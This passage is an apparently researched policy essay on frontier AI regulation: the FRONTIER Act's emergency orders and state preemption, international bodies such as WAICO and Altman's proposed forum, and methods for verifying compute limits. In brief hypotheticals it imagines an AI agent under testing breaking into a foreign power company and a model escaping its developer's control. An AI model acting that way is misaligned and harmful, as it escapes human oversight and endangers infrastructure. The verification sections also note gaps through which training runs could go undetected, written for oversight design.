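Anthropic replies that its thresholds exempt smaller companies. This is a good answer for start-ups, but a weaker one for a well-funded challenger that has just crossed a threshold and has a tenth of Anthropic's revenue. The 60-to-90-day wait is harder to explain as self-interest, because it would apply to developers with much stronger models, and a leader would have to wait while its competitors caught up. The wait would help the leader only if it also delayed a rival that was about to overtake it.

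Capture would more likely come after the law passed, through daily contact between regulators and companies. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. After two of the planes crashed and killed 346 people, congressional investigators found in 2020 that Boeing had withheld important information and that the FAA's oversight had failed. Evaluators stationed inside AI companies would face similar pressures, because they would depend on the company's staff for information and might hope to work for it later. Governments can reduce the danger by moving evaluators between companies, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does with its resident inspectors, and by making them wait before joining a company they have overseen.

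Sacks is right that people should be suspicious when companies help write their own regulations. But the same suspicion applies to the White House accord, which Meta's chief executive drafted and which lets each company set its own standards. In a September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), more than a dozen organisations instead asked senators to have the government set binding standards and require independent audits. That proposal would give AI companies less control than either the accord or a system of evaluators they choose themselves.

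### Political misuse

A government that can block a dangerous model could also block a safe one because its developer had annoyed the president. In the early 1970s, while *The Washington Post* was investigating Watergate, people with ties to President Nixon challenged the licences of two Florida television stations owned by the newspaper's parent company. The challenges failed, but the company spent more than $1 million on legal costs.

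Anthropic offers lawmakers several safeguards. They could require the agency to go to court for each penalty, with a faster procedure for imminent risks. They could also let it act only on one of the four listed violations, not on its own judgment that a model is dangerous. That would make it much harder for the agency to invent a safety concern, but it might be unable to respond if government scientists discovered a danger that the developer and its evaluator had both missed. A better compromise would let the agency rely on its own tests if it published the evidence and persuaded a judge.

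The FRONTIER Act puts more trust in the commerce secretary. An emergency order would work as follows:

1. The secretary issues a provisional order, usually after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. It can last up to 45 days.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The secretary must then hold it and decide within 30 days, and has to show that the evidence supports the order.
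3. The secretary can issue a final order with written reasons. It expires after 90 days, and renewing it requires a new finding based on the current facts.
4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington.

Congress would get a copy of every order within three days. Anyone who deliberately violated an order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would stop a president from avoiding the hearing by announcing an emergency, but it wouldn't stop an official who gave a different reason for the restriction.

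A more serious gap in the safeguards is that no court could review a provisional order, except on constitutional grounds, until the secretary issued a final one. A secretary who let the provisional order expire could therefore delay a model by 45 days without having to defend the decision before an ordinary court. The secretary couldn't repeat the order on the same facts, but the delay could still cost a company a great deal. The hearing offers limited protection because the secretary also chooses the hearing officer. Letting a judge review the order within about a week would fix most of this while still allowing the secretary to act quickly.

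### Federal and state law

Obernolte and Trahan want a single national standard instead of a "patchwork" of state rules, according to a statement from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that their first draft, in June, proposed overriding state AI laws for three years. The narrower FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own rules on disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. States could still protect children and regulate how businesses use AI.

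In comments published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on independent AI auditing, called the new bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far. The bill makes one important improvement on the state laws by requiring developers to report stolen weights even if nobody has been hurt. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. Members of the public could confidentially report a critical safety incident, but the bill doesn't protect an employee who does so from being fired.

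A bigger problem is that the bill could override state laws before any of its own measures begin. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of laws the bill aims to override, and the bill sets no delay for doing so. If it became law on 1 January 2027, officials would have until the end of June to set up incident reporting. Developers wouldn't need a safety framework until January 2028, and the largest might not need a licensed evaluator until the middle of that year.

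The Institute for Security and Technology warned of the same gap in OpenAI's blueprint, which would copy much of the state laws into federal law and then override the state versions. Congress could avoid the gap by keeping each state rule in force until the federal rule that replaces it takes effect.

Another question is whether states should be able to go further than Congress. The September letter calls for a federal "floor" that states can build on, and Anthropic would support overriding state law only if the federal law were at least as strict as its own framework. Companies reasonably object to filing similar reports under several slightly different laws. Letting them file one report that every jurisdiction accepts would solve most of that problem, and states could still respond if Congress did nothing for another few years.

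### Congress in December 2026

Congress had not passed a federal law on frontier AI by early December. Kelley reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pushing in August for a committee to consider the FRONTIER Act in September. A competing bipartisan bill from Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). On 19 November, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published the outline of another (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

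Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, which could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). They would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto.

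## International bodies: members, leadership and powers

An American law on frontier models wouldn't bind a Chinese developer, and neither government is likely to accept rules the other wrote. Several existing or planned international bodies could help with this problem. They differ in who can join, who leads, who funds them, whether companies take part and whether members have to obey decisions.

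### Votes, money and seats for companies

The UN General Assembly gives each of its 193 members one vote. In an AI body with the same rule, the United States and China would together hold about 1% of the votes, although they produced 94 of the 107 notable models that the UN Scientific Panel counted for 2025. If governments instead weighted votes by the number of notable models, the United States would have 55% and could pass any measure on its own. China would have 33%, and the rest of the world would share 12%.

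The Global Environment Facility funds environmental projects in poorer countries. When its members can't reach consensus, a decision needs the support of 60% of the participating countries and of countries that gave 60% of the money. An AI body could vote the same way, but count computing power in place of money. The United States could then block a rule but couldn't impose one on its own. Such a body would probably make few decisions, but the countries with the most capable models would be more likely to respect them.

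A body that relies on one large contributor is easy to weaken. After President Trump announced in January 2025 that the United States would leave the World Health Organization, the WHO cut its planned budget for 2026–27 by about a fifth. Donations from AI companies could fill the gap, but they would create the same conflict of interest that arises when a developer hires its own auditor. A compulsory fee on large developers, collected by governments, would be safer because no company could threaten to stop paying.

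Companies can also take part without controlling the result. At the International Labour Organization, each country sends two government delegates, one employers' delegate and one workers' delegate, and all four vote separately. An AI body could give the employers' seat to companies and the workers' seat to independent scientists or consumer groups.

### The UN route

The UN's Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired it. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes the Dialogue as a platform where "every country has a seat at the table". Companies, academics and campaign groups could attend and send written proposals on subjects such as open-source software and shortages of computing power in developing countries. Finlay (2026) argued afterwards in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* that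 a roadmap for dealing with the risks already exists.

Guterres used the meeting to announce a child safety pledge, a network for training and cooperation, a Global Fund for AI, and an initiative on environmental transparency, according to *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026). None of these gives the UN authority over a developer. In 2024, a UN advisory body had considered an agency with monitoring and enforcement powers, but left the idea for later in case the risks became more serious.

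In Barbados in November, Guterres called for a framework to be set up within a year. It would include independent ways to evaluate powerful AI systems, and countries would tell each other about serious incidents and near misses, Xinhua reported. But he also said that no single model would suit every country, according to *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026). He wanted comparable tests and common terms, and he wanted each country to be better able to check that AI works safely in local conditions. This framework would fall well short of an inspectorate, and governments could adopt much of it one part at a time.

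More than 250 delegates from governments, companies, AI safety bodies, universities and civil society attended the Barbados summit. Prime Minister Mia Mottley argued there that a country must be able to understand and supervise AI systems to protect its people. This is the best argument for giving small states a voice, because they will bear some of the harm from models they had no part in building. Local testing would also find problems that a foreign developer might never look for, such as dangerous mistranslations in Tigrinya.

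The summit's Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity focused on money and skills for the Global South. That emphasis is reasonable, because a vote in an international body would do little for a government with nobody able to understand a system card. However, more computing power in Barbados wouldn't give its officials access to an unreleased model in California.

Participants also wanted support for an international effort to keep frontier models under human control, and this demand didn't come only from poorer countries. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, had issued a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", and a Finnish minister said the summit had heeded it, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*.

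UN Secretary-General Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026 (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), so most of the negotiations on the framework will fall to his successor, who can bring governments together but can't make them agree.

#### The American objection

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI".

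A serious argument for this position is that, if each country had one vote, governments with no frontier developers could impose costs on American companies and bear few themselves. Some of these governments censor their own citizens and might use a safety rule to demand that AI models avoid political subjects. An AI body could reduce this danger by covering only a few risks, such as biological weapons and loss of control, and by requiring more than a simple majority for decisions.

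The objection is weaker against the bodies the UN has set up so far, since neither the Dialogue nor the Scientific Panel can give orders. A framework without the United States could still set common definitions and a form for reporting incidents, but it couldn't get an evaluator into OpenAI or Anthropic.

### WAICO

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, but no country formally announced that it would join until 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reports that they included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, with 10 countries from Africa and 12 from Asia. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica signed in the last two days of July (每经网, *多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》*, 2026). By November WAICO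 had 38 founding members. Its members include Brazil and Indonesia, so it extends beyond China's closest allies.

Under the agreement, WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) gives its aim as making AI "beneficial, safe and fair". *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (孙 and 周, 2026) reports that the agreement also covers WAICO's structure, decision procedures and membership. Members are to follow the principle of sovereign equality, which in most organisations means one vote each. China would then have no formal advantage, but as host and founder it will probably have a lot of influence over the staff and work programme.

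After signing the agreement, governments also have to ratify or accept it. China's legislature approved it on 6 November (北京日报 (2026), in *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*), making China the first to ratify. Russia's government accepted it later that month and told its foreign ministry to notify China (Казаков (2026), in *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*). On 9 November China's foreign ministry was still discussing preparations to get the organisation running (曹 and 孙 (2026), in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*).

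WAICO's three priorities are to train people and widen access to AI in developing countries, to match countries that need technology with those that can supply it, and to support the UN's work on AI. None of these would stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model. 孙 and 周 also say that membership won't place unnecessary restrictions on any country's AI development or stop it from cooperating with others. In Ho and colleagues' scheme, this makes WAICO a Frontier AI Collaborative, which spreads access, and not an organisation that sets and enforces safety rules.

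Xi Jinping presented WAICO as a way to "answer the call of the Global South", according to People's Daily Online's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). China would also benefit, because more countries would use Chinese models, adopt Chinese standards and perhaps side with China against American controls on chips. The offer could still help a country that can't afford to build its own AI.

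Recent events have made China's offer more attractive. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered restrictions on foreign access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to withdraw both for a time, and only Fable 5 was back by early July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). A ministry that had built a service on Fable 5 would have lost access to the model. It could have kept using a downloaded open-weight Chinese model whatever the US or Chinese government did.

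WAICO's relation to the UN is less clear. China Economic Review, summarising the Chinese magazine Caixin, describes WAICO as an attempt to shape AI governance outside the UN system. China insists that WAICO will strengthen the UN, and Guterres attended the signing. China's claim would be more credible if WAICO used the UN's definitions and incident reports instead of writing rival ones.

### Altman's forum

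In July 2026 Sam Altman proposed an international forum led by the United States. It would set standards, provide impartial analysis of what AI can do and how dangerous it is, and make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". Government representatives and independent technical experts would take part. Altman wrote in the *Financial Times* that the forum could act as "a governance mechanism over the labs" and protect against commercial pressure to race.

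OpenAI's position has changed since 2023, when it wanted a body like the IAEA that could inspect systems and restrict their use. Altman still mentions the IAEA, but he also mentions aviation safety rules and international financial standards. In May 2026 Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, said OpenAI would support a US-led body that included China, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026).

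American leadership makes the plan more acceptable to the United States but less acceptable to China. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan partly because it seemed to preserve an American lead, and China could object for the same reason to a forum in which the United States decides who has followed the rules. Altman also argued that no single country should dominate AI, which is hard to reconcile with putting one country in charge. A rotating chair and a fixed procedure for deciding who loses access would help address these objections.

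The reward for following the rules may also be too small. The 2026 Singapore Consensus estimates that a country excluded from the forum could use a free open-weight model at most about a year behind the best closed ones. That lag would matter a lot for defending against new cyberattacks, but much less for running a tax office. The threat of exclusion would also fail if one leading developer stayed outside the forum and sold to excluded countries.

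Altman's plan also has a gap in how it would penalise developers. A country might lose access to AI for breaking the rules, but the forum would need some other way to penalise OpenAI, which already has its own models. SiliconANGLE reports that analysts writing for Brookings wanted the G7, a group of rich democracies, to accept the industry's help with standards only if the resulting agreement was enforceable. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had discussed common standards with G7 leaders in France shortly before.

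Brookings's condition seems right, and governments could meet it without creating a world regulator. Suppose the forum agreed that, before each frontier model is released, an outside team must test whether it could help someone make biological weapons. Each government could write the requirement into its own law and set the fine. A developer that skipped the test would then face a penalty in every member country where it did business, even if the forum had no power to punish it.

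### How aviation and finance enforce their rules

The aviation and financial bodies that Altman mentions have little power of their own. They review how well governments apply common standards, and other governments or banks then penalise countries that do badly.

Every member country of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has a vote in its assembly. The assembly elects a 36-member council, which has to include the countries most important to air transport. The council adopts the safety standards. A country that can't or won't follow a standard has to tell ICAO how its own rules differ. ICAO's auditors check whether each national regulator has adequate laws, trained inspectors and a way to get problems fixed, and warn the other members if they find a serious weakness.

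In 2015 ICAO issued such a warning about Thailand, partly over how its regulator licensed airlines. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the United States downgraded the country's safety rating that December. Thailand set up a new regulator and re-examined its airlines, and ICAO lifted the warning in October 2017. ICAO hadn't fined anyone, but Thailand depends heavily on tourism, so the limits on flights were reason enough to act.

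The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, is not based on a treaty. It has 40 members, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards. Officials from other governments evaluate each country, and FATF puts those with serious failings on a "grey list". Banks then treat business with them as riskier. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 paper for the International Monetary Fund that a listing reduced the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP.

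That is a severe penalty for a body whose recommendations aren't legally binding, and most of the countries it falls on had no seat when FATF wrote the rules. Governments can also use the process against rivals. In 2021 India's foreign minister told members of his party that Pakistan was on the grey list because of India's efforts.

Larger economies are less vulnerable to this kind of pressure. In 2014 reviewers for the Basel Committee, which sets standards for bank regulators, rated the European Union "materially non-compliant" with the committee's rules on bank capital, but European banks kept their access to foreign markets. Most frontier developers are in the United States and China, the two countries best able to ignore such pressure. Changing how either country regulates AI would probably take joint action by the EU and several other large markets.

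### Belfield's International AI Agency

In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organisation along the lines of ICAO and FATF. It would certify countries whose regulators met international standards, so it wouldn't have to inspect every company. If 20 companies in six countries were training frontier models, for example, the organisation would need to review only the six national regulators, which would oversee the 20 companies.

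In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed a different body, an International AI Agency. Like the IAEA, it would monitor companies and data centres directly and might send its own inspectors. It would also develop common safety standards and spread the benefits of frontier AI to its members. Belfield describes the difference between the two proposals as a matter of degree.

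Certifying regulators is cheaper and intrudes less on companies, but a weak regulator can then mislead everyone who trusts it. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, other countries' regulators had relied heavily on the FAA's approval of the plane. After the second crash, China and most other countries grounded it before the FAA did. An international body could reduce this risk by also repeating a few of the regulators' tests on models it picks at random.

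Belfield expected the agency to grow in five stages:

1. National institutes evaluate new frontier models.
2. Their network develops ways to share data and test models together.
3. Governments agree on common safety standards at AI summits.
4. The agency begins to check compliance, at first by comparing what companies publish with what they promised and with what independent testers find.
5. It tries out audits and inspections of data centres.

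Governments can stop at any stage of this sequence and keep something useful. So far they have done parts of the first two stages, through American and British tests of unreleased models and the international network's joint exercises. The third stage has gone badly. In Seoul in 2024, governments promised to work on thresholds for severe risk ahead of the next summit, in Paris. At that summit, the United States and Britain refused to sign even a general statement.

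Countries would have a practical reason to accept Belfield's agency, because it would affect their supply of chips. Under a companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries the agency had found compliant with its standards. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly restricts exports of nuclear material to countries without nuclear safeguards. Belfield thinks the agreement would need only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to start, because companies there control the main steps in making the chips.

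Chips are a stronger incentive than the access to models that Altman offers, because a model's weights can leak and a rival may give away a model nearly as good. Chips are hard to copy, and new generations come out so quickly that a country that stockpiled them would soon fall behind. The agreement would also affect almost no one else, since Belfield and co-authors estimated that state-of-the-art AI chips make up about 1 in 400,000 of all chips.

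Belfield admits that the plan would encourage smuggling and efforts to do more with fewer chips. It could also create resentment in countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which import many advanced chips and might lose access until they had built a regulator. It also relies on capability continuing to depend on ever larger training runs. If better algorithms let developers train dangerous models on modest hardware, controlling the best chips would achieve much less.

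China's membership is a more difficult question. Belfield thought China probably wouldn't join, given its rivalry with the United States, its anger about chip controls and American fears that Chinese inspectors would spy. An agency of American allies would then be unable to monitor the organisations that produced about a third of the notable models in 2025. Belfield replies that China is already cut off from the best chips, so it would benefit from an agreement that offered a way to regain access. That is true, but China would have to open its data centres to a body made up of its rivals, and it has less reason to do so each year as its own chips improve.

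### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China can also deal with each other directly. After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. Neither is a regulator, but an incident channel could prevent a disaster if, for example, an AI agent being tested by an American company broke into a Chinese power company and Beijing mistook the intrusion for an attack by the US military.

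Experience with nuclear weapons suggests that such a channel needs constant staffing and routine use. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after a crisis in which messages between the two leaders had taken hours to arrive. In 1987 they agreed to open centres staffed day and night, which went on to exchange thousands of routine notices about missile tests and other activities. Because the staff used the link all the time, they knew that it worked and who was at the other end.

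American and Chinese officials have a poorer record of communicating during crises. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence ministry declined a call from the American defence secretary. An AI channel that officials used only in emergencies might fail in the same way. Regular messages about minor incidents would make it more reliable, and each side could leave out the details of its models. The channel would also depend on companies reporting incidents quickly to their own governments, so that officials could warn the other side.

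Talks between two countries are quicker than talks among 193, and these two have most of the frontier developers. But bilateral talks exclude every other country. If a model escaped its developer's control and spread to computers in Barbados, the channel would not require anyone to tell the Barbadian government.

A bilateral deal can later become a wider one. In 1963, after years of negotiations, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in less than two weeks to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They then opened the treaty to other countries, and more than 100 signed within months. Smaller countries had no say in the text, but many had campaigned for a ban and got most of what they wanted. An agreement between the United States and China on a few dangerous uses of AI could expand in the same way.

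### Several bodies or one

Political scientists use the term "regime complex" for a set of overlapping institutions with none in charge. AI already has one, which includes the UN's bodies, WAICO, the Council of Europe's convention, the OECD's principles and the network of testing institutes. Robert Keohane and David Victor argued in 2011 that a regime complex could suit climate change better than a single treaty, because governments could act where they agreed and adapt more easily.

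A single body is vulnerable to its most powerful members. The World Trade Organization's only court of appeal for trade disputes stopped working in 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. The European Union and some other members set up a substitute the following year. If the UN panel lost its funding, governments would still have the International AI Safety Report as a substitute.

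The main danger of having several bodies is that countries and companies will choose the weakest. Shipping has had this problem for decades. Owners can register a ship in almost any country, and Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40% of the world's tonnage. International rules leave much of the enforcement to the country of registration, which collects fees from shipowners and may not want to lose their business. In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a tanker registered in Liberia, spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil off Brittany.

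European governments responded with port inspections rather than a single world registry. In 1982 fourteen countries' maritime authorities agreed to inspect ships of any foreign flag in their ports and to detain the dangerous ones. They also publish how often ships from each registry fail inspection. An owner can still choose a lax registry, but that no longer helps much if the ship has to call at a participating port such as Rotterdam.

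A similar rule for AI would require every frontier model to pass the same tests before a company could sell it in a large market, regardless of where the developer was based or which bodies its government had joined. This would work for models that companies sell through the cloud, but less well for open-weight models, which people can download without the developer selling anything in their country.

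Overlap also burdens small countries more than large ones. The United States can send specialists to every meeting, while Barbados may have to choose which ones to attend. The political scientist Daniel Drezner has argued that overlapping institutions therefore tend to help powerful states, which can take each question to the body where they expect to win. Smaller states can save effort by sharing delegates, as Caribbean countries already do in some trade talks.

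Whether international bodies can safely overlap depends on what they do. Two scientific panels can correct each other, and two testing networks may catch different flaws. Two incident reporting systems can also work if they use the same form, which is a good reason to settle Guterres's common terms early. But if two bodies set different conditions for access to the same technology, the stricter conditions may have little effect. Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp compared centralised and fragmented AI governance in 2020. They thought a well-designed central body could do better than fragmentation, but a badly designed one could be worse because it would be so hard to replace.

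Today's AI bodies can't undercut each other much because hardly any of their rules are binding. That would change if Altman's forum withheld models from countries that hadn't adopted its safety tests. Indonesia, for example, could refuse the tests and get a slightly older Chinese model through WAICO, which promises its members no unnecessary restrictions. The United States and China could prevent this by agreeing on the same minimum tests for the most dangerous abilities, even if they kept competing for members in other ways.

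## Checking compliance with an international agreement

The United States, China and other governments could agree that developers in their territory must give notice before starting a training run above 10^26 FLOP. This would be about as mild as an agreement on frontier AI could be, since it bans nothing. To trust it, each government would still need to know where the world's AI chips are, what the chips at declared sites are doing, and whether anyone has a large undeclared site. Without those checks, the agreement would be as weak as the ban on biological weapons, which has no verification system.

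### How many chips a run needs

An H100, the Nvidia chip that researchers often use as a unit of computing power, can do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data from each other, so a reasonable assumption for a large training run is 40% of that maximum, or 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

- 10^26 operations ÷ 4 × 10^14 a second = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds
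- 2.5 × 10^11 ÷ 86,400 seconds in a day ≈ 2.9 million chip-days
- 2.9 million chip-days ÷ 100 days ≈ 29,000 chips

This assumes the chips are identical, run day and night, and never fail. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) allows about 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100s, so the site would draw roughly 29 megawatts.

A fixed threshold gets weaker as technology changes. If chips become four times as fast, the same run needs only about 7,200 of them. If the run takes 290 days instead of 100, it needs only 10,000 H100s. A run spread over several sites doesn't need 29,000 chips in any one building, so the threshold has to apply to all the operations that go into a model, not just those at one site. In all these cases the developer still has to give notice, but the run is harder to detect. Better algorithms can bring a model below the threshold, so that no notice is required. If developers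 learn to get the same abilities from a quarter of the operations, they can match today's 10^26 model with 2.5 × 10^25.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests lowering the threshold whenever a model matches earlier results on a broad set of tests with less compute. That would keep the rule up to date but make it harder to check, because a tenfold cut in the threshold would mean finding sites a tenth the size. Governments could also try to restrict research on algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check compliance with such restrictions, including search warrants and reviews of training code. Some of these methods aren't ready, and reading researchers' code would be far more intrusive than counting chips.

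### The methods compared

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms as deployable now, near-term, needing research, or speculative. The ratings are one author's reading of published work, and they do not cover interviews or whistleblowers. For those, the table uses *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper.

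| Method | What it can establish | What it reveals about secrets | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales records and chip registries | Who owns the chips and where they should be | Customers and the size of each company's stock | Trade data now, full registry near-term |
| Power and satellite data | Where large sites are and whether they are running | Little | Now for large sites, near-term for recognising AI work |
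| On-site inspection | Whether the chips match the declaration | The site's layout and equipment | Now |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Undeclared runs or sites, and what people intended | Anything the person knows | Whistleblower programmes ready, effectiveness unclear |
| Logs and partial re-running of training | What a declared run did | Potentially code, data and weights | Billing records now, proof of training needs research |
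| Chips that report their use | Location and operations performed | Perhaps only a total, depending on the design | Location by software near-term, metering needs research |

### Finding the chips

An agreement could start with existing sales records. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher and colleagues (2025) propose collecting the last few years of records from chip makers and distributors. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but has identified the buildings that house only 15% of them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for, which would be enough for about 35 of the sample runs at once.

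New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all the advanced processors, and only three firms make the specialised memory. A registry could record each chip when it leaves the factory and whenever someone sells, installs or scraps it. The records would have to be very accurate, since 29,000 chips is only 0.14% of the world's stock. If a registry missed one chip in 500 and the missing chips were all in one place, they would be enough for the run.

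Known chip smuggling has been too small to supply the sample run. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an American case involving at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips over about eight months. At roughly $30,000 each, that is a little over 5,000 chips, less than a fifth of what the run needs, though other smuggling networks may have escaped notice.

Satellites can look for undeclared data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate this as highly feasible within a year. Large data centres can be identified by their unusual cooling equipment and the heat they give off all day. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, but may miss smaller ones. Their usefulness therefore depends on the compute threshold above which an agreement bans training runs. Existing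 proposals set this threshold between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP.

| Threshold | H100s for a 100-day run | Approximate power | Would satellites find an ordinary site of this size? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 0.3 MW | No |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 3 MW | Not reliably |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 29 MW | Probably |
| 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 | 290 MW | Almost certainly |

The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may do better. It also applies only if nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is hiding it, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out undeclared sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, a range that includes the number used in the sample run.

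Finding a building doesn't establish what it is used for. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites can distinguish AI data centres from other kinds. Electricity records help a little, and Scher and colleagues expect governments to share them more readily than other intelligence. But by one estimate the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, so an unexplained 29-megawatt site would justify an inquiry but would be weak evidence of a violation.

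### Inside a declared site

Inspectors can count the chips, compare serial numbers with the registry, and check seals and cameras, much as nuclear inspectors do. Ansari sees no technical obstacle to this, but inspections take a lot of staff and don't provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors also can't tell by looking at a chip whether it is training a model or answering customers' questions.

People who work at a site are likely to know whether it is violating the agreement. Using 29,000 chips for 100 days takes engineers, technicians and managers, and any of them might talk. Baker and colleagues propose narrow, confidential channels so that an employee can report a violation without publishing the company's code. How well this works depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. Protecting a witness from their own government is also much harder than protecting one from an employer.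 Interviews can also fail because a well-prepared employee may lie convincingly.

Inspectors can check a developer's training logs by repeating parts of the training. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model's weights and records the data used between copies. An inspector picks a stretch between two copies at random, repeats the training from the first copy and checks that the result matches the second. Small differences are normal because chips don't always add numbers in the same order. If a developer had falsified 5% of the stretches, an inspector who re-ran 60 of them would have about a 95% chance of including at least one falsified stretch (1 − 0.95^60). To protect trade secrets, the inspector could do this work on a small cluster that both sides trust. Nobody has yet shown that the method is secure against a determined cheat at the scale of a frontier training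 run.

Inspectors can confirm declared work by re-running it, but to find undeclared work they also have to compare the total computation a site could have done with the amount recorded in its logs. A site with 50,000 H100s could do about 1.7 × 10^26 useful operations in 100 days. If its logs show 1.2 × 10^26, then 5 × 10^25 are unaccounted for, which is half the threshold. The chips may have been idle, and power meters can help inspectors check this.

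Several recent proposals would begin with companies' accounts of their compute use. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants companies to report how much compute they use for AI research, safety research and customers, and outside auditors to check the figures. He argues that almost any plan to slow AI, short of switching off the chips, depends on such reports. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, think strong auditing could hold the error to about 6%. That would be accurate enough to show that a company had moved half its chips from research to serving customers. But 6% of a 500,000-chip fleet is 30,000 chips, enough to hide the whole sample run.

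### Chips that report on themselves

A chip that counted its own operations and signed the total would remove much of this uncertainty without disclosing code or data. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and power, but Nvidia designed them for debugging rather than to resist tampering. Ansari cites estimates that developing secure versions would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough of them to reach data centres.

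Checking a chip's location is simpler. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply, which can't travel faster than light. A chip diverted from Europe to China would reply tens of milliseconds late, which is much easier to measure than the few microseconds Belfield gives. By one estimate, the system would cost less than $1 million over several years.

A government with a good laboratory could probably defeat the protections on a few chips. Ansari argues that this is tolerable if attacks are too slow to repeat on thousands of chips and leave marks that inspectors can find. Sabotage at the factory would be more serious because it could affect every chip in a production run. China and the United States would each have reason to suspect reporting hardware designed by the other's companies. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026)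 describes one way around this problem, by recording from outside a cluster all the data that enters and leaves it. Someone still has to check whether the recording matches the declared work.

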